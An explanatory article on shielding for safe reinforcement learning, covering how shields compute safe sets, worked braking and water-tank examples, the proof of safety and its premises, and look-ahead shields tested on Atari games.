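# Shielding in reinforcement learning: checking each action against a model of how objects behave

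## What a shield is and what it needs

Shielding is a safety technique for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. A shield is a second program, separate from the learner, that predicts where each proposed action leads and blocks the action if it could make a forbidden state, such as a collision, unavoidable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) defines shields as mechanisms that provide formal safety guarantees by stopping unsafe actions at run time, both during learning and in later use, while restricting the learner as little as possible. A formal guarantee can be proved, but the proof is about a model of the world, so a shield doesn't protect against dangers that its model leaves out.

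### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle on a straight road, and every 0.5 seconds a controller decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. The controller is the agent, and the road, the obstacle and the car's mechanics make up the environment. The state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. After every action, the environment passes into a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that might be slightly above zero for each metre of progress and well below zero for a crash. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the total reward.

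The usual mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. That is why the car's state has to include speed: from the distance alone nobody could predict where the car will be half a second later. The agent maximises the expected value of the return,

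$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The agent isn't given the transition function, so it has to learn what its actions do by taking them, which can cause harm. A car that has never hit anything has no data showing that accelerating close to an obstacle ends badly, and in plain reinforcement learning it gets that data by crashing. One crash is not enough. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each agent for 500 million steps, which would be almost eight years of driving at two decisions a second. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but not on a road or in a laboratory with people in it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, when the agent has stopped experimenting and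 always takes the action it rates best, that action is not guaranteed to be safe.

### Penalties, cost limits and blocking

Adding a penalty for crashes to the reward can discourage them, but the size of the penalty matters. According to *ROSARL* (2023), a penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can make learning slower. Both problems appear in experiments. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a respectable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) tested a grid-world robot that, with large penalties for unsafe moves, never reached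 the top score it achieved without them.

*ROSARL* partly answers the question of how large the penalty should be by deriving one for which the learned behaviour provably minimises the probability of visiting unsafe states. That guarantee covers the behaviour after training, not crashes during training, and the minimum probability may still be above zero.

Even writing a sensible reward for driving has proved hard. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and ran simple sanity checks on their reward functions. One check compares the risk a function allows with the risk people would accept, and most of the functions tested failed it. They also found a function that penalizes lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

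Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward and gives it a number of its own. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a cost, and the designer sets a threshold $d$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\pi(s)\le d,$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $C^\pi(s)$ is the same sum for costs. This spares the designer from fixing an exchange rate between crashes and kilometres. Several algorithms adjust that rate themselves during training, by learning a multiplier that weighs cost against reward.

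The constraint applies only to an average. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25, and their speed-limit tasks charge a fixed cost for each step above the limit. If that cost is 1, a robot can speed on twenty steps of every episode and still count as safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a relaxed setting, in which the final policy may exceed the threshold slightly, from a strict one, in which it may not exceed it at all. Both settings limit expected cost, so neither rules out a crash on a particular trip. According to the same paper, many reinforcement learning methods also commit significant violations during training.

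A shield removes or replaces actions that would take the agent out of the safe states, but the agent's objective is still to maximise its reward. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the safety specification during both learning and execution. The guarantee that the agent never visits a forbidden state therefore holds from the first day of training onwards, provided that the model is right and the shield stays on. Where the environment is partly random, designers often settle for a bound on the probability of such a visit. The shield has to stay on after training because an agent whose mistakes have always been corrected can finish training with those mistakes still in its policy.

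Könighofer and colleagues compare agents with and without a shield in a simulation where a drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone flies about. The unshielded agent eventually learned from its collisions to avoid them. The shielded agent never collided, because its shield assumed that the other drone was actively trying to hit it. A grid world favours the method, because the people who write the shield's model also wrote the world it describes.

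### The four parts of a shield

A shield consists of a symbolic state, an object model, a safe set and a backup action.

The symbolic state is the short list of named quantities that the shield computes with. For the car, these are distance and speed. The agent may receive something different, such as camera images, so somebody also has to write a function that translates observations into the symbolic state. The software library of Pranger and Könighofer requires the user to supply this function. The symbolic state can be very coarse. In a driving test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car circled a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In their test on *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of collected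 divers directly from the simulator, a source that a car on a real road doesn't have.

The object model describes how the agent and the objects around it move in response to actions. For the car, it is a pair of equations that calculate distance and speed half a second later from the current distance, speed and chosen action. Other shields use a transition table or a full simulator. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature and the delivery address in the drone example. It can also be inexact, but only in one direction. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to include everything the real environment can do, and allow it to include more.

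The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids every forbidden state forever, according to the object model. A state can therefore be unsafe well before a crash. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A shield that checked only for collisions within the next half second would let a car accelerate until a collision was half a second away, which would be too late for braking to help.

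The backup action replaces a rejected action, and for a car the natural choice is to brake. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose a fixed action, the allowed action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. A shield also needs a fallback in case the car still ends up outside the safe set, for example because the model was wrong about the brakes. No action is then guaranteed to be safe, so the shield can only choose the least dangerous one.

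In one step of the loop, the translation turns the car's sensor readings into a distance and a speed, and the agent proposes to accelerate. The shield feeds the distance, the speed and "accelerate" into the object model, which predicts the distance and speed half a second later. The shield then checks whether that pair is in the safe set. If the model allows several outcomes for the action, all of them must be in the safe set. If the action passes the check, the car accelerates as proposed. If it fails, the car brakes. Either way, the environment produces a new state and a reward, the agent updates its policy, and the cycle starts again half a second later.

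Much of the checking can be done in advance. Pranger and Könighofer's library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and then looks up the stored values. The scheme comes with a proof that a car starting inside the safe set always has at least one permitted action.

### Before the agent or after it

In the loop above, the shield comes after the agent and corrects its choice. Alshiekh and colleagues call this post-posed shielding, and later papers call it post-shielding. The shield can also come before the agent, test all the available actions and give the agent a list of those that pass. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and later papers call it pre-shielding. Far from the obstacle, the car's agent can choose among accelerating, coasting and braking. Closer in, the list shrinks to coasting and braking, and finally to braking alone.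 If $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, a pre-shield is a function $S\to 2^A$ from states to sets of actions, and a post-shield is a function $S\times A\to A$ from a state and a proposed action to the action the car carries out.

Pre-shielding and post-shielding allow the same actions when built from the same safe set, so the choice between them is mostly practical. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that won't be trained further. However, when the shield replaces an action, the agent experiences the consequences of an action it didn't propose, which can distort what it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent rank several actions, from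 which the shield takes the first safe one.

Listing actions works only when there are few of them. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a projection, which replaces an unsafe value with a nearby permitted one.

### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields come from hardware design. Some circuits are too complex to verify in full, so Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Shield Synthesis* attaching a small component that corrects a circuit's outputs as they appear. Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller can be arbitrarily elaborate, with pedestrian buttons and adjustments for the weather. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red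 for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. Bloem and colleagues required correctness, meaning that the combined system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must. Without the second requirement, a shield could hold both lights at red forever and still satisfy all three rules.

Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues credit Fulton and Platzer with independently developing a related method that uses a theorem prover.

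A traffic light shows whatever the shield outputs, so the rules alone are enough to build the shield. A car's shield controls the pedals, but the rule is about collisions, so building it also requires an object model that captures the physics linking the two. With this model, the shielded car never hit a wall in the driving test, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, since without such a model there is no way to tell which actions to permit.

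## The set of safe states and the proof that rests on it

It isn't enough for a shield to check only the next half second for collisions. Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², decides every 0.5 seconds, and is travelling at 10 m/s, 16 m from a stationary obstacle. The agent keeps proposing to accelerate. After half a second the gap is 10.75 m and the speed is 11 m/s. After a full second the gap is 5 m and the speed is 12 m/s. Both steps pass the check because neither ends in a collision. But the car now needs 14.4 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

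The mistake happened in the first half second. Stopping from 11 m/s takes 12.1 m, and the car had only 10.75 m left. Könighofer and colleagues call a state like this dangerous, meaning that it is not itself unsafe but the environment can force a visit to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. The safe set contains every state that is neither unsafe nor dangerous. The specification identifies the unsafe states, but the dangerous ones have to be computed.

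### Finding the safe set by removal

The computation starts with too many states and removes the bad ones in rounds. Write $f(s,a)$ for the set of next states that the object model allows after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $S_0$ contain every state that is not unsafe. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is certain to stay inside the current set:

$$S_{k+1}=\{\,s\in S_k : f(s,a)\subseteq S_k \text{ for some action } a\,\}.$$

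When a round removes nothing, the procedure stops, and the remaining states form the safe set. A single action has to work for every outcome the model allows, because the agent must choose before it knows the outcome.

A toy version of the car is small enough to work through by hand. It has a gap of 0 to 4 cells and a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Braking lowers the speed by one, accelerating raises it by one, up to 2, and holding keeps it the same. The model doesn't specify when during the step the speed changes, so the number of cells the car covers may equal its old speed or its new one. The car crashes if it covers more cells than the gap contains.

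| | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Speed 1 | out in round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Speed 2 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 2 | safe | safe |

The first round removes the states in which even braking can cause a crash within one step. At speed 1, a braking car may still move forward one cell, which is too far if the gap is 0. At speed 2, it may move two cells, which is too far if the gap is 0 or 1.

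Speed 2 with a gap of 2 remains in the set after the first round, since the car can't crash in the next step. But braking can leave it at speed 1 with a gap of 0, and holding the speed leaves it at speed 2 with a gap of 0. Both states have already been removed, so the second round removes this one too. The third round changes nothing. At speed 2 with a gap of 3, for example, braking leads to speed 1 with a gap of 1 or 2, and both are still in the set.

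Eleven of the fifteen states remain, and the shield can now look up its decisions. At speed 1 with a gap of 4, accelerating leads to speed 2 with a gap of either 3 or 2. Only the first is in the safe set, so the shield blocks the action, even though the car could not crash in this step or the next.

The procedure must stop, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one. It never removes a state from which the agent can avoid every unsafe state forever. If the agent has a way of acting that achieves this, the same way of acting also works from every state it could pass through. None of these states can be the first removed, because each has an action that leads only to states in the group. The result is therefore the largest set of safe states in which the agent can stay forever. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as starting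 with the unsafe states and adding dangerous ones until the set stops growing. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

### The car's safe set as a formula

Real speeds and distances vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to go through, but for a car in front of a stationary obstacle a formula does the job. Braking at rate $B$ from speed $v$ takes $v/B$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the car covers $v^2/2B$ before it stops. If $d$ is the gap, the obstacle's position minus the car's, the safe set consists of all states with

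$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Here a car that stops exactly at the obstacle still counts as safe. To check an action, the shield works out where the action leaves the car after half a second and whether the car could still stop from there. These are the results at 10 m/s:

| Action | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from then on | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
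| Brake | 4.375 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 10 m |
| Coast | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| Accelerate | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |

With a gap of 16 m the shield allows braking and coasting and rejects accelerating. With 12 m it would allow only braking.

The same sum works for any acceleration $a$ and any decision interval $T$. The gap has to cover the distance travelled during the interval plus the stopping distance from the new speed:

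$$d\ \ge\ vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

Multiplying by $2B$ and collecting terms gives

$$2Bd\ \ge\ v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2vT).$$

For full braking, $a=-B$, the second term vanishes and the condition is just that of the safe set. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality as the shield's test, with a margin $\varepsilon$ subtracted from the gap to allow for errors in the measured positions. Their printed signs don't fit together. They write the gap as $x-o$, the car's position minus the obstacle's, which is negative for as long as a forward-moving car is still approaching. They also give the safety condition once as $x-o>\varepsilon$ and once as $x-o<\varepsilon$. Replacing $x-o$ with $d=o-x$ repairs the test:

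$$2B(d-\varepsilon)\ >\ v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2vT).$$

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with the correct signs, for a train at position $x$ that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train may accelerate at rate $A$ only if $x+vT+AT^2/2+(v+AT)^2/2B\le e$.

The inequality also assumes that the car is still moving when the interval ends. A car at 1 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after a quarter of a second, having travelled 12.5 cm. The formula gives a required gap of only 10 cm, because the speed in it becomes negative, as if the car rolled backwards. For gentle braking at low speed the correct requirement is $v^2/2|a|$, but the condition printed by Hunt and colleagues doesn't include this exception. The error would affect a car with a continuous brake pedal, but not one that can only accelerate, coast or brake fully.

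### The safety game and the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe set by solving a game between two players, the environment and the agent. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the object model, and the agent chooses its actions. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The safe set, also called the winning region, contains every state from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

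The worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, depending on demand. An inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when it is open and nothing when it is closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear on the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, and the shield does not model this relationship.

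The shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can come in if nobody draws any water. The level could then rise from 93 litres to at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the specification forbids. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Closing the valve means three seconds without inflow, in which the tank can lose up to 3 litres, so the level could fall from 4 litres to 1, the lowest level that counts as safe. The level can't fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water comes in as goes out.

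Both numbers come from solving the game, not from the specification, which contains only an empty tank, a full tank and the three-second rule. Because of that rule, the water level alone doesn't determine whether the agent may close the valve, so the symbolic state must also include how long ago the valve last changed. The resulting game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues built the shield in less than a second.

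### Blocking no more than necessary

Besides safety, Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimal interference, which the traffic light shield also had to satisfy. Whenever their shield blocks an action, there is an environment, consistent with the object model and everything observed so far, in which taking that action gives a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. Since the observations don't rule out that environment, the shield has to block the action.

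Minimal here means minimal given the model. The tank's shield won't let the valve close at 3 litres, even on a night when nobody will draw hot water. The car's shield rejects acceleration at 16 m because the braking deceleration in its model is 5 m/s². If the brakes actually achieve 7 m/s², accelerating requires a gap of just under 14 m, so the shield has blocked a safe action. A designer who is unsure about the brakes still has to enter the lower figure, which makes the shield conservative. Feng and colleagues reduce this conservatism by letting the shield tighten such figures using measurements taken during operation.

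The definition covers when a shield may step in, but not which action it should substitute. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that any action that keeps the agent in the safe set can serve as the replacement. They use the one closest to the agent's proposal, though it may not be the best choice in the long run, and they describe how to choose the best replacement as an open problem.

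### The proof and its five premises

The safety of a shielded agent follows by induction from five premises:

1. The agent starts in a state that belongs to the safe set.
2. At every decision, the symbolic state that the shield uses is correct.
3. Whatever happens next in reality is among the outcomes that the object model allows.
4. Every state in the safe set has at least one action whose modelled outcomes all lie in the safe set.
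5. The shield finds such an action before the decision is due.

At the start, the agent is in the safe set by premise 1. Suppose it is in the safe set at some decision. The shield has the correct state (premise 2), an action exists that keeps every modelled outcome in the set (premise 4), and the shield finds one in time (premise 5) and allows only such actions. The real outcome is one of the modelled ones (premise 3), so the agent is in the safe set at the next decision too. The argument repeats for as long as the system runs. Since the safe set contains no unsafe states, the agent never visits one.

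The agent's policy doesn't come into this at all. It can be untrained, badly trained or deliberately reckless, and the conclusion still holds.

Every remaining state is mathematically guaranteed to have a safe action, because the removal procedure deletes any state that lacks one. The procedure may delete every state, which leaves the agent nowhere to start. A proof cannot establish that the measurements are correct, that the model covers everything, or that the computer is fast enough, because these are facts about the world. For example, brakes wear out, which makes the object model less accurate, and cameras misjudge distances, which introduces errors into the symbolic state.

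In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, if the environment does something the model rules out, play moves to what they call a paradise state, where the agent's player has won for good. That makes sense in the game, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. On the road, it means the proof guarantees nothing after the first event outside the model.

Hunt and colleagues state four assumptions of this kind and call them mild and reasonable for most practical systems. They relax the one about the symbolic state by allowing the measured positions to be wrong by up to a known amount, which the margin $\varepsilon$ covers. They don't list an assumption about computing time. They mention that finding objects in the images slows their system down, but regard this as an implementation detail. That is true in a simulator that pauses until the shield has checked the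 action. On a road, if the check takes 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s travels another 2 m before the brakes engage, so the object model has to include the delay.

### The same proof as a loop invariant

Both Hunt and colleagues and Feng and colleagues write the induction in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has the form

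$$\text{init}\rightarrow[(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}.$$

Here "ctrl" describes the decisions that the shield permits, and "plant" uses differential equations to describe the motion that follows. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" holds no matter how many times it decides and moves.

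Nobody can check infinitely many repetitions one at a time, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition $J$ that survives each repetition. Three statements about it are enough:

$$\text{init}\rightarrow J,\qquad J\rightarrow\text{safe},\qquad J\rightarrow[\text{ctrl};\text{plant}]\,J.$$

The invariant describes the safe set. For the train that Feng and colleagues model, it is $x+v^2/2B\le e$, the car's stopping condition with the point $e$ in place of the obstacle.

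The third statement is easy to verify for the car using the stopping margin $d-v^2/2B$, the distance left after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s and 16 m, the margin is 6 m. Full braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the margin is still 6 m half a second later. Coasting for that half second reduces it to 1 m. Accelerating would reduce it to −1.35 m, so the shield blocks that action. Every permitted action leaves the margin at zero or above, and the gap is never smaller than the margin.

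The third statement covers only the runs that "ctrl" permits, so a shield that permits nothing satisfies it, because there is no run that could violate it. Hunt and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a safe action is always available, and Feng and colleagues do so by letting the train brake at any time without a test.

A proof like this covers every instant between two decisions, whereas a table of states usually covers only the moments of decision. It also leaves $A$, $B$ and $T$ as symbols, so one proof applies to every train and every set of brakes. However, a person has to find the right invariant $J$ before software such as KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that both groups use, can check the three statements. Finding $J$ for a car that steers around several obstacles is much harder than writing down a stopping distance.

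### Who writes the specification

People supply everything the proof assumes. With the library of Pranger and Könighofer, the user writes the object model in PRISM, a specialised modelling language, and states the safety property and how much risk to accept. Pranger and Könighofer say that many people who work on reinforcement learning have never learned such languages, and that deciding which details a model can omit takes considerable experience. Their software generates models automatically for its own grid worlds, where the program that defines the environment already contains all the rules. With the software side solved, they consider writing the model the main remaining requirement.

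Even short rules take care. Alshiekh and colleagues state the tank's specification in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". One half of the three-second rule reads

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big),$$

which means that a valve that is open now and closed at the next step stays closed for the two steps after that. With one X too few, the valve could switch again after two seconds. The proof would go through just as well, for the wrong rule.

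Assumptions about the environment can also be wrong. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine, which must be off when there is methane and on when the water is high. These requirements conflict if methane and high water occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. Under that assumption, a shield exists and works. If they do occur together, the system has left the safe set, and the shield's behaviour is undefined when miners most need it. The paper proposes repairing the specification while the system is running.

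### More variables, more states

The removal procedure takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 100 steps, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. A car moving in two dimensions has four variables (two coordinates, heading and speed), which give 100 million. Adding a second such car brings the total to $10^{16}$. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that current methods can handle billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more.

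Making the grid coarser reduces the number of states, but it can leave the shield with no actions to permit. Each cell covers more situations, and the procedure must remove a cell if every action could lead from at least one of them into a cell already removed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a point that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance. Every orbit that starts clear of the obstacle is safe. On a coarse square grid, however, each cell contains some point whose orbit passes into a removed cell, so the procedure removes the whole grid over successive rounds.

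Their solution is to change the coordinates. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre, each orbit stays in its own row, and the procedure stops without removing anything beyond the obstacle. For a satellite that dodges several obstacles, this change cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. For a bouncing ball that the agent has to keep in motion by hitting it, they replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. This cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

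The result depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. Energy and velocity work for the ball, but with energy and height the procedure removes every cell, because you can't tell from those two quantities whether the ball is moving up or down. For a pole balanced on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no helpful constant quantity, so they fitted a curve to a rough first solution, which reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400. For the car, the stopping margin would be a good coordinate, since the edge of the safe set is a straight line at zero, but finding that coordinate requires solving the problem first.

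The 19-minute time for the ball also depended on sampling. The software tests sample points inside each cell to find where that cell can lead. The samples can miss an outcome, so the model is not guaranteed to cover everything that can happen. A method with guaranteed bounds took 41 hours on the original grid.

### Obstacles that appear on the way

All of this assumes that the shield knows where the obstacles are before it computes the safe set. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one changes which states are unsafe. Computing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. For example, Corsi and colleagues divide the area around their simulated robot into a 20 by 20 grid, and each cell may contain an obstacle, so there are $2^{400}$ arrangements.

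Instead, they prepare one shield for each cell, for use when that cell is blocked. They call the resulting family a parametric safety specification, meaning a fixed list of requirements, any combination of which may apply at a given moment. When the robot detects obstacles in certain cells, the software takes the shields for those cells and keeps only the actions that all of them permit.

The remaining actions may still lead the robot to a state where no action is acceptable to every shield. For example, one shield may let the robot pass an obstacle only on the left, while another may let it pass the next one only on the right. The software therefore runs the removal procedure again on the remaining actions. This is faster than starting from scratch because most of the unsafe transitions have already been removed.

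Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing them completely. The simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so on a real robot, adaptation that takes a few seconds per step would violate the premise about timing, even though every resulting shield is correct.

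The robot also has to deal with what it can't see yet, so Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as unsafe. The robot may then take only actions that leave it able to stay within the visible area forever. For the car, this means always being able to stop within the stretch of road it can see, as when driving in fog. With 30 m of visible road, it can hold a speed of at most 15 m/s, because it covers 7.5 m before the next decision and needs 22.5 m to stop after that.

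As the robot moves, the fence moves with it, and a newly discovered obstacle can leave the robot outside the safe set of the new shield. The software then keeps using the old shield, which is still valid for the area it was made for, and switches only when the robot is in a state that the new one covers. Corsi and colleagues prove that with this method the robot never hits anything and always has a permitted action, provided that all obstacles stand still, including those it hasn't seen. The permitted actions don't necessarily let the robot make progress, and in some of their simulations it got stuck.

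## Simulating each candidate action

Once the safe set exists, checking a candidate action takes one simulated step and a lookup:

```
accept_by_lookup(state, action):
    for each next_state in model(state, action):
        if next_state is not in safe_set:
            return false
    return true
```

The lookup takes the same time whether the danger is one step away or a hundred, because the set already accounts for everything that can happen later. But computing the set beforehand can be infeasible. An Atari 2600, an early games console, has 128 bytes of memory, which allows $2^{1024}$ different states, or about $10^{308}$. No computer could run the removal procedure on that many states.

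Alternatively, the shield can simulate more at each decision. It can simulate many possible futures for a fixed number of steps, or a single future in which the backup policy takes over right after the candidate action.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A look-ahead shield accepts an action if it finds at least one way of continuing that avoids every unsafe state up to the look-ahead horizon $H$. For a deterministic object model, which predicts exactly one next state, the search looks like this:

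```
accept_by_look_ahead(state, action, H):
    next_state = model(state, action)
    if next_state is unsafe:
        return false
    if H = 1:
        return true
    for each later_action:
        if accept_by_look_ahead(next_state, later_action, H - 1):
            return true
    return false
```

The designer has to supply a test for unsafe states and a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action, but doesn't have to compute a safe set. The search may have to go through every sequence of $H$ actions, and with $n$ actions to choose from at each step, there are $n^H$ sequences.

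One safe continuation is enough because the agent and the shield will choose the later actions too. Requiring every continuation to be safe would make the shield useless. For example, the car at 10 m/s and 16 m from the obstacle would crash if it braked for one step and then accelerated for three, so with a horizon of four steps, the stricter rule would reject even braking. That rule makes sense only for things the agent doesn't choose, such as another driver's actions.

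The weak point of the search is the line that returns true when the horizon runs out. It accepts any state in which nothing bad has happened yet. Suppose the car's agent proposes to accelerate at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, and the shield has a horizon of three. The most cautious way to continue is to brake fully from the second step on:

| Simulated step | Action | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Gap left |
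|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 10.75 m |
| 2 | Brake | 4.875 m | 8.5 m/s | 5.875 m |
| 3 | Brake | 3.625 m | 6 m/s | 2.25 m |
| 4 | Brake | up to 2.375 m | crash at 3.7 m/s | none |

The crash happens only in the fourth step. After three steps the car still has 2.25 m of free road, so the shield accepts the action. When the shield checks again half a second later, the gap is 10.75 m and the speed is 11 m/s. Every sequence of actions now ends in a crash within three steps, so the shield detects the danger one decision too late.

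*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same failure with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it can't detect that a conveyor belt with no way off leads to another vat.

For the car, a longer horizon solves the problem. Stopping from 11 m/s takes five steps, the last only partly used, so a horizon of six covers every case at this speed. With three actions, that means up to 729 sequences. At 30 m/s the horizon has to be 14, which raises the maximum to almost 4.8 million.

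### The Atari emulator as an object model

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a look-ahead shield that uses an Atari emulator as its object model. The emulator is a program that reproduces the old console on a modern computer. The shield tries out a sequence of actions in the emulator, checks whether anything unsafe happens, and returns the game to its earlier state. Nobody has to write down how the objects move, and the predictions are exact because the same emulator runs the game. Cars have no such emulator for the road, so a shield for driving could not get exact predictions this way.

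A person still has to define what counts as unsafe, and Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties by hand. Some are based on the number of lives left and some on the score. Others need a program that checks the colours of certain pixels or tracks objects on the screen, and writing these took the most work and was the most prone to mistakes. In *Assault*, for example, the player loses a life if the gun fires too often and overheats, and a bar at the bottom of the screen shows the heat. The number of games is given as 30 in the section on the properties and 31 in the introduction. The second figure is better supported because it also appears in the extended abstract published the same year, although that abstract lists 42 properties instead of 43.

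The first tests used agents without a shield. The agents came from five well-known learning algorithms, A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven trained agents and 301 combinations of agent and property. Each combination got 30 runs, which differed in how long the game idled before the agent took control. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe, which happened in 72 of the 301 cases. Of the properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only 4 were satisfied by every agent.

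Some of the violations were easy to avoid. Every agent let the gun in *Assault* overheat, even though stopping fire one frame earlier would have prevented it. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training for a high average reward is poorly suited to ruling out the worst case. They also found that the shielded agents scored only slightly higher than the unshielded ones, so the agents had little to gain from learning to be safe.

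With a horizon of three steps, the shield repaired all the violated properties that Giacobbe and colleagues considered simple, and some harder ones that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. With a horizon of five and no further training, the DQN and IQN agents fully satisfied the "shallow" properties, for which a safe way out always exists at most 10 frames before the violation. But 26 of the 43 properties for DQN, and 21 for IQN, failed in every run both with and without the shield.

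In *Bowling*, for example, one property requires the ball to hit at least one pin. A miss becomes visible hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it, and by the time it falls within the shield's horizon, the player can't prevent it. Extending the horizon that far is infeasible because there would be too many action sequences to check. The console has 18 possible actions, so a horizon of three means up to 5,832 sequences, a horizon of five up to 1,889,568, and a horizon of 100 about $10^{125}$.

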